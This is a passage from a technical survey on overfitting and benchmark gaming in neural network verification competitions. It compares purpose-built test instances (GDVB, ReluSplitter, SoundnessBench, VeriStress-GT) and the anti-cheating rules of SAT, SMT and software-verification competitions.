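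The earlier calculation of score inflation was based on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between the outcomes of two configurations. The numbers of shared timeouts can also be used to check this assumption. On SDPdMLPA, MIPVerify's default and its portfolio agreed on 95% of the images, which implies a correlation of about 0.83. On mnistnet, the correlation was about 0.76. For Venus, it was about 0.76 on SDPdMLPA and 0.49 on mnistnet.

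These figures compare a default with a portfolio, so the correlation between two single configurations may differ. Still, the assumed correlation seems reasonable for some cases and too high for others. At a correlation of 0.49, choosing the best of 50 equally good configurations on 100 instances would inflate its score by about 8 points instead of 5.

Other settings can be tuned to improve bounds. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* reports that configured bounding functions improved the global lower bound by 25% on average. An improvement from −4 to −3 still leaves the instance unsolved, so researchers have to count additional proofs separately.

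### When more tuning makes test results worse

In the earlier example of 50 equally good configurations, tuning inflated the score on known instances but did not lower it on new ones. In practice, configurations differ in quality, so a longer search can also make a tool worse. Suppose configuration A has a true solve rate of 65% and solves 66 of 100 training instances. The search later finds configuration B, which has a true rate of 60% but happens to solve 68. Replacing A with B raises the training result by two points but lowers the expected test result by five.

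Researchers call this over-tuning. Frank Hutter and colleagues observed it in their work on ParamILS, a configurator that preceded SMAC and mostly changes one setting at a time. As the search continued, performance improved on the training instances but got worse on the test instances.

Separate validation instances help because a configuration that does well by luck on the search instances is unlikely to be equally lucky on the validation instances. König's team used half of their 184 images for validation. Holding out instances leaves fewer for the search, and the validation results also become biased if researchers use them to choose among many configurations.

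More tuning instances reduce the role of luck but make each configuration slower to test. Cotino (2025) set out to measure this trade-off in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*. Cotino used Auto-Verify, a program that combines SMAC and Hydra with several verifiers, to tune nnenum on VNN-COMP's MNIST benchmark. The experiments used 8 to 512 tuning instances and portfolios of one to three configurations. Cotino also compared tuning on the benchmark's three networks with tuning on only one.

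Each search had 24 hours. The default configuration took an average of 47 seconds per test instance, so one pass through 512 similar instances would take about 6.7 hours if nnenum ran them one after another, and the search could complete only three passes. With 8 instances, it could complete about 230 passes, but a configuration that did well on so few instances might easily have done so by chance.

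Every tuned portfolio did worse than the default, with penalised averages of 346 to 624 seconds against the default's 339, so the experiment could not show the best balance. Using a single network did not help.

These results are not evidence of overfitting, because the portfolios were no faster on the training instances either. Cotino suggests that a serious bug in the tuning process could explain the failure. The published table contains identical results for portfolios of one and two configurations at 16, 32 and 64 tuning instances, which may be a reporting error.

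Cotino had already found another bug in Auto-Verify. The program did not pass the tuned settings to the verifiers, so a supposedly tuned α,β-CROWN ran with its defaults. The bug showed in its running times, which were almost identical to the default's on every instance. Researchers should therefore check that the verifier received the new settings before concluding that tuning has little effect. They can also rerun the tuned tool on its training instances, where a working search should normally produce a gain.

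### Newer verifiers and default settings

MIPVerify and Venus are older tools that run on CPUs, so results obtained with them may not apply to the GPU-based verifiers that now lead VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues cite two later works that are more relevant to GPU-based verifiers in the description of the baseline tool SuperSimple. They cite the first, a 2026 paper by Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos on automated configuration of α,β-CROWN, for the complexity of configuring state-of-the-art verifiers.

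The second work is a 2025 paper by Kaulen, Matthias König and Hoos, which the description cites for the growing computational demands of verification. The researchers use features that take little computation to predict whether a branch-and-bound verifier will solve an instance within a given time, and stop the run early if it probably will not. They tested the approach on several verifiers and benchmarks, including recent ones from VNN-COMP.

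A user who stops hopeless runs early may need different settings from a team that tunes for VNN-COMP, where long unsuccessful runs carry no penalty.

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared eight verifiers, five running on CPUs and three on GPUs, with their default settings, as users who do not tune would run them. They used 79 image classifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, and chose 100 images for each classifier. The study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

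No verifier was best on every instance. König gives the following counts for networks with only ReLU activations, at a radius of 0.012.

| Images and verifiers | Instances | Solved by at least one verifier | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five CPU verifiers | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, five CPU verifiers | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| MNIST, three GPU verifiers | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10, three GPU verifiers | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

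One weak verifier is enough to reduce the number in the last column to zero. A more informative measure is how many instances a group of verifiers could no longer solve without a particular member. König, Bosman and colleagues call this the verifier's marginal contribution in an earlier workshop paper, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*. If one verifier solves 80 instances and another solves 50, including 10 that the first cannot solve, the second has a marginal contribution of 10. They report that Neurify and VeriNet did similarly well on the CIFAR-10 networks, although each solved many instances that the other did not.

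The assessment includes no tuned versions for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much tuning helps. The default settings may also have benefited from earlier work on the same networks, since König and colleagues took all 79 from public repositories used in verification research, and some had appeared in VNN-COMP 2022. The assessment therefore shows how verifiers perform with default settings on familiar kinds of networks, but not necessarily on new ones.

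König and colleagues see their study as complementing VNN-COMP. Researchers could compare the two sets of results directly by running the competition versions of the tools on these 79 networks. If a tool led only with its competition settings, it would suit an expert better than an ordinary user.

### How to measure the gap between known and new instances

Neither VNN-COMP's reports nor the experiments described here compare a competition tool's score on the instances its team used for tuning with its score on newly drawn instances. Researchers could make this comparison with existing tools and generators.

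They would first fix the tool versions, using the commit hashes that teams submit. They would then run each tool with its submitted settings and with its defaults, on the known instances and on several new draws from the same generator. Let S be the solve rate with the submitted settings and D the rate with the defaults. The overfitting gap is

gap = (S_known − D_known) − (S_new − D_new).

In the earlier example, tuning raised the solve rate from 60% to 70% on the known instances and from 60% to 66% on new ones, so the gap is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points. Subtracting the default's results is necessary because the new instances may be easier or harder than the known ones. If both configurations' solve rates are five points lower on the new instances, the gap is zero.

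Each comparison between configurations should use the same instances and the same type of machine. Researchers should also repeat some of the runs that finish close to the time limit, because these may succeed once and fail the next time. A new draw of instances should exclude the known ones, which limits benchmarks with small image collections. For tinyimagenet_2024, about 630 of the estimated 830 suitable images would remain, enough for three separate draws of 200.

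The measurement would be noisy for a single benchmark. Suppose there are 100 known instances, both configurations have a true solve rate of 60%, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.8. With one new draw of 100 instances, the standard error of the gap is about 4.4 percentage points. Three draws reduce it to 3.6 and ten draws to 3.2. More draws cannot reduce it below 3.1, because the set of known instances stays the same size.

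An overfitting gap of 5 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance on one benchmark. Averaging over ten benchmarks with ten draws each would reduce the standard error to about 1 point, which is enough to detect the gap. If each set has a six-hour limit, running two configurations on the known instances and ten new draws would take at most 132 hours per tool and benchmark. At the 2022 price of about $3 an hour, testing two tools on ten benchmarks would cost at most about $8,000. Three draws would cost a little over a third as much and be almost as precise, but ten would better show how often the ranking changes between draws.

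Starting from the 2022 and 2025 competitions would take less work, because teams fixed their settings before the final test sets became public. For benchmarks whose scored instances were newly drawn, the competitions already provide the submitted tools' results on new instances. If the instances that teams had before the deadline are still available, researchers could run the archived tools on those and add the runs with default settings.

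The main difficulty is finding a default that the team has not already tuned to the known instances. If the default is equally overfitted, subtracting its results hides the overfitting. Researchers could check for this by using SuperSimple to measure whether a new draw is harder, although the instances that are hard for its simple method may differ from those that are hard for a more advanced verifier. A version of the tool released before the benchmark would also be a useful comparison, if it supports the networks.

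Even a gap close to zero would not rule out overfitting to the networks if every draw uses the same ones.

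## Tests with modified and purpose-built instances

Drawing new images leaves the networks unchanged and does not show which answers are correct. Four methods address these limitations. GDVB trains new networks of different sizes and structures, and ReluSplitter rewrites an existing network in a form that is harder to verify. SoundnessBench and VeriStress-GT construct instances whose correct answers their designers know in advance.

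### GDVB: varying the network and the property

Anyone who wants to vary networks first needs to know which differences affect verifiers. In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues ran small experiments on digit classifiers, changing one factor at a time. They found nine factors that can affect a verifier's running time or the number of properties it settles. Seven concern the network, including the number of neurons, the types of layer and the input size. The other two are the property's radius and the image it is centred on.

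The same change could affect one tool and not another. For example, a larger radius slowed the verifier ReLuplex but not Neurify. Even retraining one network from different random starts changed how many properties the verifier Planet settled, so a result on a single trained network depends partly on chance.

GDVB, published in 2020, starts from one real network and property and generates variants of them. Testing every combination of factors would take too long, so it uses a covering array, a table of settings in which every pair of values for any two factors appears at least once. Xu and colleagues use DAVE-2 as an example, a network that computes a car's steering angle from a camera image. DAVE-2 has five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and four fully connected layers, in which each neuron uses every output of the layer before. In the example, each of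 three factors either keeps its original value or is halved.

| Variant | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of 100% and 50%, so four networks cover every pair, whereas covering every combination would take eight. The array leaves out the network with 50% in all three columns and can miss an effect that appears only when three factors coincide. The reduction in problems grows quickly with the number of factors. The full experiment on DAVE-2 had seven factors with five or six values each, which allows 112,500 combinations before impossible ones are ruled out, and GDVB covered the pairs with 44 problems.

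For each row, GDVB removes layers, shrinks the rest and trains the new network to imitate the original. Xu and colleagues trained five versions of each network and ran nine verifiers with a limit of four hours per problem. They did this for DAVE-2 and a large digit classifier, which gave 30 problems. The table shows the average number of problems that seven of the verifiers solved.

| Verifier | Digit classifier, 30 problems | DAVE-2, 44 problems |
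|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| ERAN, DeepPoly version | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| ERAN, DeepZono version | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| ERAN, RefineZono version | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Planet | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| ReLuplex | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| BaB | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The top of the ranking was the same for both starting networks, but Planet and ReLuplex changed places. The gap between them on DAVE-2 is smaller than Planet's variation between retrained versions, so it could be due to chance. But ReLuplex appeared to do better than Planet on small networks with only fully connected layers, and Planet appeared to do better on larger networks and those with convolutional layers. The ACAS Xu networks are small and fully connected, so a ranking based on that benchmark alone would have favoured ReLuplex, whose developers introduced the ACAS Xu properties.

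Neurify's original code was literally fitted to a benchmark, since it worked only for one verification problem. Xu and colleagues had to use a modified version to run it on anything else. That version still came first, so the method itself was strong.

GDVB is the best suited of the four methods to testing for overfitting to networks, although Xu and colleagues did not tune any tools and so did not measure overfitting. Researchers could calculate the overfitting gap using GDVB's variants in place of newly drawn instances. Developers could tune to a published set of variants, but organisers can train new ones with different sizes and starting weights, so that a script that identifies networks by their parameter counts would find no match.

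This protection takes a lot of computing time. Generating and training the DAVE-2 variants took 158 hours, and running the nine verifiers took another 772. All the variants are also derived from one network, so a tool can do well on them and still do badly on a different task.

### ReluSplitter: the same function in a harder form

Changing a network usually changes the correct answers too. ReluSplitter, described in Li and Nguyen's *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, avoids this by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole input set, and a verifier never has to split a stable ReLU. ReluSplitter replaces a stable ReLU with unstable ones.

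In their example, a neuron computes ReLU(z) with z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The value of z therefore lies between 3 and 7, and the ReLU is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

a = ReLU(z − 4.5)

b = ReLU(4.5 − z)

m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

If z is at least 4.5, then a is z − 4.5 and b is 0. If z is below 4.5, then a is 0 and b is 4.5 − z. In both cases the sum inside m is z, so m always equals ReLU(z). But the input of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable.

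Before the rewrite, a verifier could treat the neuron's output as exactly z. If it now bounds a and b with separate straight lines, it may only be able to show that the output is at least z − 0.94. The rewrite also raises the number of unstable ReLUs in the small example network from two to four, which increases the number of possible combinations to consider from 4 to 16.

Li and Nguyen tested the method on four VNN-COMP benchmarks, using only instances that the verifiers could solve quickly in their original form. They gave the verifiers three times the original time limit on the rewritten instances. Because a larger network can be slower to verify due to its size alone, they also built a control version with the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability. The control splits ReLU(z) into ReLU(pz) + ReLU((1 − p)z) for some p between 0 and 1, and both parts are stable whenever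 the original is.

MNIST_FC consists of fully connected digit classifiers, and 41 of its instances qualified. The table gives the extra time for the rewritten versions as a multiple of the original time, so a value of 5 means the rewritten version took six times as long as the original.

| Verifier | Average extra time | Median extra time | Timeouts out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 11.6 | 0.10 | 3 |
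| Marabou | 5.6 | 0.72 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 5.4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| nnenum | 6.5 | 3.73 | 1 |

Li and Nguyen summarise these results as an average slowdown of over five times, which is correct but incomplete. For α,β-CROWN, half of the instances took at most 10% longer, and a few extreme cases produced the high average. They explain that on very easy instances a verifier spends most of its time starting up, so the rewrite makes little difference.

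The effect was stronger on oval21 and SRI_ResNet, two benchmarks of image classifiers. α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 rewritten instances, each of which had taken less than 120 seconds in its original form. Li and Nguyen reran these with a 1,200-second limit, and 48 remained unsolved.

The control versions mostly took about as long as the originals, which supports the claim that instability causes the slowdown. On SRI_ResNet, however, α,β-CROWN's average extra time was 3.1 for the control and 6.2 for the rewritten version, so about half of the average slowdown came from the added neurons alone. Marabou was over 20% faster on the MNIST_FC controls than on the originals. These differences suggest that a tool's speed can depend noticeably on how a network is written.

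ReluSplitter tests robustness to change more than overfitting. The rewritten problem is harder for these methods, so a slowdown is not evidence that developers tuned a tool too closely to the original network. To detect overfitting, researchers would have to compare how much a tool slows down under tuned and default settings. ReluSplitter also offers a limited check of soundness. The original and rewritten instances have the same correct answer, so a tool that reports sat for one and unsat for the other must be wrong, but the check misses a tool that gives the same wrong answer for both. Li and Nguyen found no contradictions, although nnenum crashed on some rewritten instances.

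Developers could easily tune their verifiers to ReluSplitter. The weights of a and b are negative multiples of each other, so a program could look for such pairs and merge each one back into a single neuron. That would recover the original network and much of the lost speed, but it would do little for ordinary networks, where such pairs are presumably rare. Changing the seed would not expose the trick, because the pairs remain even when ReluSplitter subtracts a different number and scales the weights differently.

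VNN-COMP 2026 included relusplitter_2026, a benchmark made with this method. Nguyen is also one of NeuralSAT's developers, so the NeuralSAT team could have worked with such networks earlier than its rivals. However, NeuralSAT showed no consistent advantage in the published experiment. It had the fewest timeouts on MNIST_FC, but on oval21 it timed out on many rewritten instances that α,β-CROWN solved.

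### Why unknown correct answers are a problem

VNN-COMP relies on counterexamples from other tools to expose false proofs, but those tools may not find any. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

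Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculate bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so an error in the library can produce the same false proof in both, and a majority vote would count that error twice.

Developers can catch some errors without knowing any correct answers. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, which came tenth in 2026, runs a network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it stay within the bounds ACT has calculated. A value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong, but the samples may miss the inputs that produce such values.

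### SoundnessBench: hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues train networks to violate a property at a chosen point, and make that point hard for an attack to find. A tool that claims to have proved the property must be unsound.

The networks are small, with 10 to 75 inputs and two classes. For each one, the researchers choose 20 random input points and plant a counterexample near ten of them. The other ten have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. Training then pursues two goals at once. At each planted point, the network should prefer the wrong class, and the training penalty is

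max(0, lead of the correct class + 0.01).

The penalty falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The second goal is to classify all other nearby inputs correctly. In each round of training, an attack searches for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the network trains on those from the last 300 rounds. When Zhou and colleagues used only the last ten rounds, none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden.

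After training, each network was attacked with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and with a second, combined attack. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in the 26 networks.

Zhou and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported ten false proofs when they split on ReLUs, and seven and four respectively when they split the input range. All of these errors came from two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of neighbouring values with their averages. auto_LiRPA treated the distance between blocks as always equal to their width, which was wrong for these networks, and it gave no warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the error.

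The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 hidden counterexamples in two transformers and a network with an S-shaped activation function. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, although neither supports the transformers.

A clean result on the benchmark does not show that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT skip a random share of the cases created by branch and bound. On the four networks they used, the first false proof appeared only when the tools skipped between 38% and 45% of the cases, so a tool that skipped a third of its cases would have passed. The benchmark seems better at detecting errors that affect every instance with a certain layer, such as the one in auto_LiRPA.

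Developers can tune their tools to SoundnessBench, although it is designed to test soundness rather than overfitting. Each planted counterexample changes every input by at least 98% of the permitted maximum, so it always lies close to a corner of the input range. An attack could start its search at the corners, and a network with ten inputs has only 1,024 of them. A tool could also recognise these small networks and answer "unknown" whenever it would otherwise claim a proof, which would avoid the penalty without fixing the error. Organisers can train new networks to counter such tuning, but they would also have to vary where they plant the counterexamples.

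The VNN-COMP 2026 results are consistent with some such adaptation. In the original experiment, α,β-CROWN found at most 65% of the hidden counterexamples for any type of network and usually none. On soundnessbench_2026, it solved all but one instance. However, the 2026 instances may have been easier, or the tool may have improved in ways that also help on other problems. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against any stronger attack that verifiers adopt. Their group includes Huan Zhang, who advises the team behind α,β-CROWN, the tool in which the benchmark exposed an error.

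### VeriStress-GT: properties known to be true

To test whether a verifier can prove true properties, researchers need instances whose properties are known to hold, because a tool that never claims a proof passes every test with hidden counterexamples. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) provides nine ways to construct such instances, collectively named VeriStress-GT.

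One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that can't both be inactive. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the two ReLUs receive 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x. Each input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so both ReLUs are unstable. But the inputs add up to 1, so the larger one is never below 0.5. The network takes the larger output from each pair and uses the smallest of these as the score of the correct class. Every other class scores 0, so the correct class always wins by at least 0.5. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately cannot rule out that both are zero, so it needs a lot of extra computation to find the proof.

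Another construction uses MIP to calculate the exact radius at which a network's prediction first changes. The property holds for any smaller radius and fails for any larger one, so the researchers can place an instance as close to that radius as they like.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances with a limit of 600 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 13 of the 14 instances with paired ReLUs, while NeuralSAT solved six. Of the 31 exact-radius instances, NeuralSAT solved 27 and α,β-CROWN solved 19. A benchmark with only one of these constructions would therefore have given a misleading comparison of the two tools.

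Several verifiers also reported counterexamples that cannot exist, many of them when the radius was 0.999 times the exact limit. Rounding and the small constraint violations that solvers accept can make a point just outside the limit look like a valid counterexample. VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 to deal with this problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that the old tolerance on inputs effectively enlarged the permitted range, which could make a true property false. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both count as correct.

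The organisers now check inputs exactly but still tolerate small errors in the output, so a false counterexample within that tolerance could still earn full points. They accept this because the program that checks counterexamples also rounds its results.

The more serious error appeared in separate tests with a radius slightly above the exact limit, where the property is false. A popular open-source verifier incorrectly reported some of these instances as proved. The error was in the step that simplifies a MIP problem before solving it, and it affected properties that can be violated in several ways, such as local robustness with more than two classes, where any of the wrong classes could win. The verifier's developers have since corrected the error. The 225 true instances could not have exposed a false proof, so a good test of soundness needs both true and false properties.

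The known answers are not equally certain. For the paired ReLUs, a few lines of algebra prove the answer. The exact radius depends on the numerical accuracy of the MIP solver. For each of 22 instances based on polynomials, the researchers searched 50 times for a violation and kept the instance if every search failed. This is good evidence that no violation exists, but it is not a proof, so a verifier that reports a violation on one of these instances may be right.

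VeriStress-GT mainly tests soundness and specific weaknesses of verification methods. Its networks are artificial, so a poor result does not show that a tool has overfitted to realistic benchmarks. Developers could also tune to the published constructions. For example, a verifier could recognise the paired ReLUs and apply the short proof directly for any seed. To prevent this, organisers would have to keep the construction itself secret until the tools were final.

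Troxell and colleagues also provide a way to check whether new instances are as hard as known ones. They calculate five measures of difficulty without running a verifier to completion, including the share of unstable neurons and the looseness of simple interval bounds. For the last 16 instances of MNIST_FC, the interval bounds were below the smallest lead found by sampling, and the gap was at least 200,000 times that lead, which helps explain why verifiers timed out. Researchers measuring overfitting could compare these values for the known and new instances. If the values are similar, a drop in a tool's solve rate on the new instances is less likely to come from harder problems.

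## Fresh test instances in other solver competitions and in machine learning

Other kinds of solvers have had competitions on shared benchmarks for much longer than neural network verifiers have. The organisers of those competitions also had to decide how much of the test to reveal in advance, and the rules of three large competitions in 2026 differ widely on this.

### The SAT Competition, SMT-COMP and SV-COMP in 2026

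According to its *Benchmarks* page, the SAT Competition requires each team in the Main Track to submit 20 instances that have not appeared in an earlier competition. At least 10 of them must be hard enough that the solver MiniSat cannot solve them within a minute, but easy enough that the team's own solver can solve them within an hour.

A team has to run its solver on its own instances to check the upper limit, so it can also tune on them. If ten teams enter and keep their instances secret, each team knows only a tenth of the new problems, and all teams have the same advantage. The page does not specify whether teams can see each other's instances before the deadline, and in June 2026 it still listed the selection method as "TBA". The upper limit also lets a team choose problems that suit its own method, because the rule does not require that any other solver be able to handle them.

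SMT-COMP is a competition for SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to formulas about integers, arrays and other kinds of data. Its instances come from SMT-LIB, a public library. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik set out the current rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (2026). The organisers select instances at random from the library's 2025 release. From a group of more than 1,000 instances, they take 500 plus a tenth of the number above 1,000, so they take 1,500 from a group of 11,000. They then disguise the selected instances slightly, and the rules prohibit solvers from relying on features that identify known instances, which they class as cheating.

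Weber, Conchon and colleagues (2019), in *The SMT Competition 2015–2018*, explain that anyone can contribute instances to the library and competitors can tune their solvers to them, so the organisers have to publish all eligible instances before the final deadline. Otherwise, developers who contribute instances could have a private advantage. Publishing the instances makes the competition fairer but does not prevent overfitting, since every team can tune to the same library.

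SMT-COMP also has a good rule for choosing the seed. Each team submits a number with its solver, and the organisers take the sum of these numbers modulo 2^30, leaving out those from their own solvers. They then add 100 times the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index on a trading day after the solver deadline, dropping any remaining decimals. If the teams submit 5, 17 and 1,000 and the index opens at 20,123.45, the seed is 1,022 + 2,012,345 = 2,013,367. Neither the teams nor the organisers can know the seed while a team can still change its solver. The organisers already used this method in 2016, scheduling the index reading for the day after the final deadline (Conchon, Déharbe and colleagues, 2016, *11th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2016)*). VNN-COMP could adopt the same rule without changing its instance generators.

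SV-COMP compares tools that verify ordinary software, and its tasks are public. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports 36,402 tasks for C programs, up from 33,353 a year earlier. During a training phase, teams can repeatedly submit new versions of their tools, and the organisers publish the results of running them on the tasks. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before this phase ends, then run the final tools on the same tasks. For the 2026 competition, the schedule on SV-COMP's *Community Meetings* page set the freeze for 7 November 2025 and the final tool deadline for late November.

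SV-COMP restricts tuning in a different way. Its *Submission* page requires each tool to use one set of parameters for all categories, whereas VNN-COMP has let teams choose settings for each benchmark. A tool can still examine a program and choose a method, but its developers have to build that choice into the tool.

| Competition | Scored instances in 2026 | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition | Teams must contribute 20 new instances each; selection method not announced by June | Instances from other teams |
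| SMT-COMP | Random selection from a public library | Disguised instances and a ban on recognising them |
| SV-COMP | Public collection of programs | One set of parameters for all categories |

SV-COMP also asks verifiers for a witness, which is evidence that a separate program can check. A tool that only stored the expected answers would often have no such evidence. This protection is weaker in several categories, including programs with arrays and with floating-point numbers, because the competition does not support witnesses of correctness for them, according to Beyer and Strejček.

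### How Weber recognised disguised instances

Weber (2016), in *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks*, tested whether SMT-COMP's disguise would stop a solver from looking up answers in the public library. The program that applies the disguise, called a scrambler, had been in use since 2011. It worked in seven steps:

1. Remove comments and anything else that has no logical effect.
2. Replace the names with x1, x2 and so on, in the order in which they first appear.
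3. Shuffle variables that the formula introduces together.
4. Shuffle the parts of an expression whose order does not matter, such as the two numbers in a sum.
5. Turn some comparisons around, so that a < b becomes b > a.
6. Shuffle the declarations, which list the names in the formula.
7. Shuffle the constraints.

The seed determines the random choices in steps 3 to 7. However, step 2 always gives the same names to the same original file, and sorting undoes the other changes. Weber therefore wrote a second program that sorts wherever the scrambler shuffles and always writes comparisons in the same direction. Here is a small example with three variables declared in the order speed, limit, top:

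| Version | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Original | speed < limit; limit + 3 < top |
| Scrambled | x3 > 3 + x2; x2 > x1 |
| Scrambled, then sorted | x1 < x2; x2 + 3 < x3 |
| Original, renamed and sorted | x1 < x2; x2 + 3 < x3 |

The last two rows are identical, so scrambling did not disguise the instance. Weber sorted all 154,238 instances from the main track of 2015 in this way, calculated a short fingerprint for each and stored it with the known answer. During the test, a "solver" sorted each scrambled instance, calculated its fingerprint and looked up the answer. It answered every instance correctly, taking about 0.05 seconds on average and at most 37 seconds.

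Weber compared the look-up program with a hypothetical solver that matched the fastest real solver on each instance. Even that solver timed out on 482 instances and took 223 times as long in total. The look-up program could not solve any new problems, so its score would have been worthless to users.

In response, Weber added a step after step 2 that randomly shuffles the names. If x1 becomes x3, x2 becomes x1 and x3 becomes x2, the example reads x3 < x1; x1 + 3 < x2, and sorting no longer produces the stored version. Three names have only six orders, so trying every renaming would be easy, but 50 names have about 3 × 10^64.

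Weber proved that recognising an instance after this change is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. No known algorithm solves it in polynomial time for all graphs, but many cases are easy. In the example, only one variable appears in both constraints, so it must be "limit", and the other two follow. Weber warned that many of the library's instances might be easy to recognise too.

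A cheating solver could also narrow the search by counting variables and constraints, because the scrambler leaves both numbers unchanged. Hiding these numbers would require changing the problem's size, which Weber wanted to avoid because it could change how long solvers take. Retraining a neural network similarly leaves its parameter count unchanged.

The improved scrambler took 28% longer over the whole library, and Weber expected the competition to use it in 2016. Neither the 2026 rules nor SMT-COMP's published description of its current scrambler lists the steps, so they do not confirm that the change is still in place. Weber had no reason to believe anyone had ever cheated in this way. Most competing solvers were open source, and a winner gained little besides the respect of colleagues, which cheating would have destroyed.

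### Disguising an old instance or drawing a new one

Disguising an instance prevents a solver from looking up a stored answer, but it does not remove the effect of tuning. If a developer chose a branching rule because it solves a particular formula, the rule will probably also solve a renamed copy, which has the same structure. In the earlier example, tuning raised the number of solved instances from 120 to 140 out of 200. The tuned solver would probably still solve about 140 if those instances were disguised. It solved only 132 of the 200 new instances, which revealed the overfitting.

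Scrambling can detect when a solver succeeds by luck because of how a problem is written. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, note that small changes to the input often change an SMT solver's performance greatly. A configuration may therefore solve an instance within the time limit only because a useful variable happens to come first. Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, revisited scrambling for SAT solvers to make comparisons more robust. They also observed that researchers rarely use cross-validation or other protections against overfitting. Running ten scrambled copies of each of 100 formulas gives a better estimate of performance on those formulas, but it adds no new formulas to the test.

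Disguising neural networks would be even less effective. Organisers could reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, without changing the network's function. Fifty neurons can be ordered in as many ways as 50 names in a formula, but neurons usually have different weights. A verifier could therefore sort them by one of these weights to recover a standard order, as Weber sorted constraints. Organisers could also rescale the weights, but a verifier could adjust for that too.

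New instances can fail as a test if they duplicate old ones. Among 196,375 instances in the SMT library, Weber found 30,799 that duplicated another instance, or about 16%. Of these, 21,084 were exact copies, and the others became identical only after sorting. One instance had 1,499 versions. A researcher who randomly divided such a library into tuning and test instances would put copies of the same problem in both groups. Researchers can also use sorting honestly, to help remove duplicates before they divide the instances.

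### The rebuilt image test sets and the Kaggle study

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether years of reusing the same test images had inflated results in machine learning. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they followed the original procedures as closely as possible to build new test sets of about 2,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested a wide range of existing classifiers on them.

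Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but the order of the classifiers barely changed. An extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to more than one extra point on the new one.

This pattern is the main reason Recht and colleagues did not blame reuse of the test sets. If researchers had increasingly fitted their classifiers to the old images, the latest improvements should have been smaller on the new images, but they were larger. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, despite the attempt to match the originals.

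*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained much of the drop on ImageNet. Recht's team had matched the new images to the old ones by how often human workers agreed with the label. With only a few workers per image, an unclear photograph could get a high rating by luck, and this happened more often in the new collection. After correcting for this error, Engstrom's team estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A lower score on new instances is therefore poor evidence of overfitting unless researchers check that the two sets are equally difficult.

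*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, largely avoided this problem. Participants repeatedly submitted predictions and saw their scores on one part of the test data. Kaggle determined the final ranking with another part that it used only once. If participants had overfitted substantially, the scores they saw during the competition should have been much better than their final ones. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of this.

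Both studies examine the repeated use of hidden or separate test data. Such data may not protect against overfitting when a system has learned from the answers.

### Test problems seen in training

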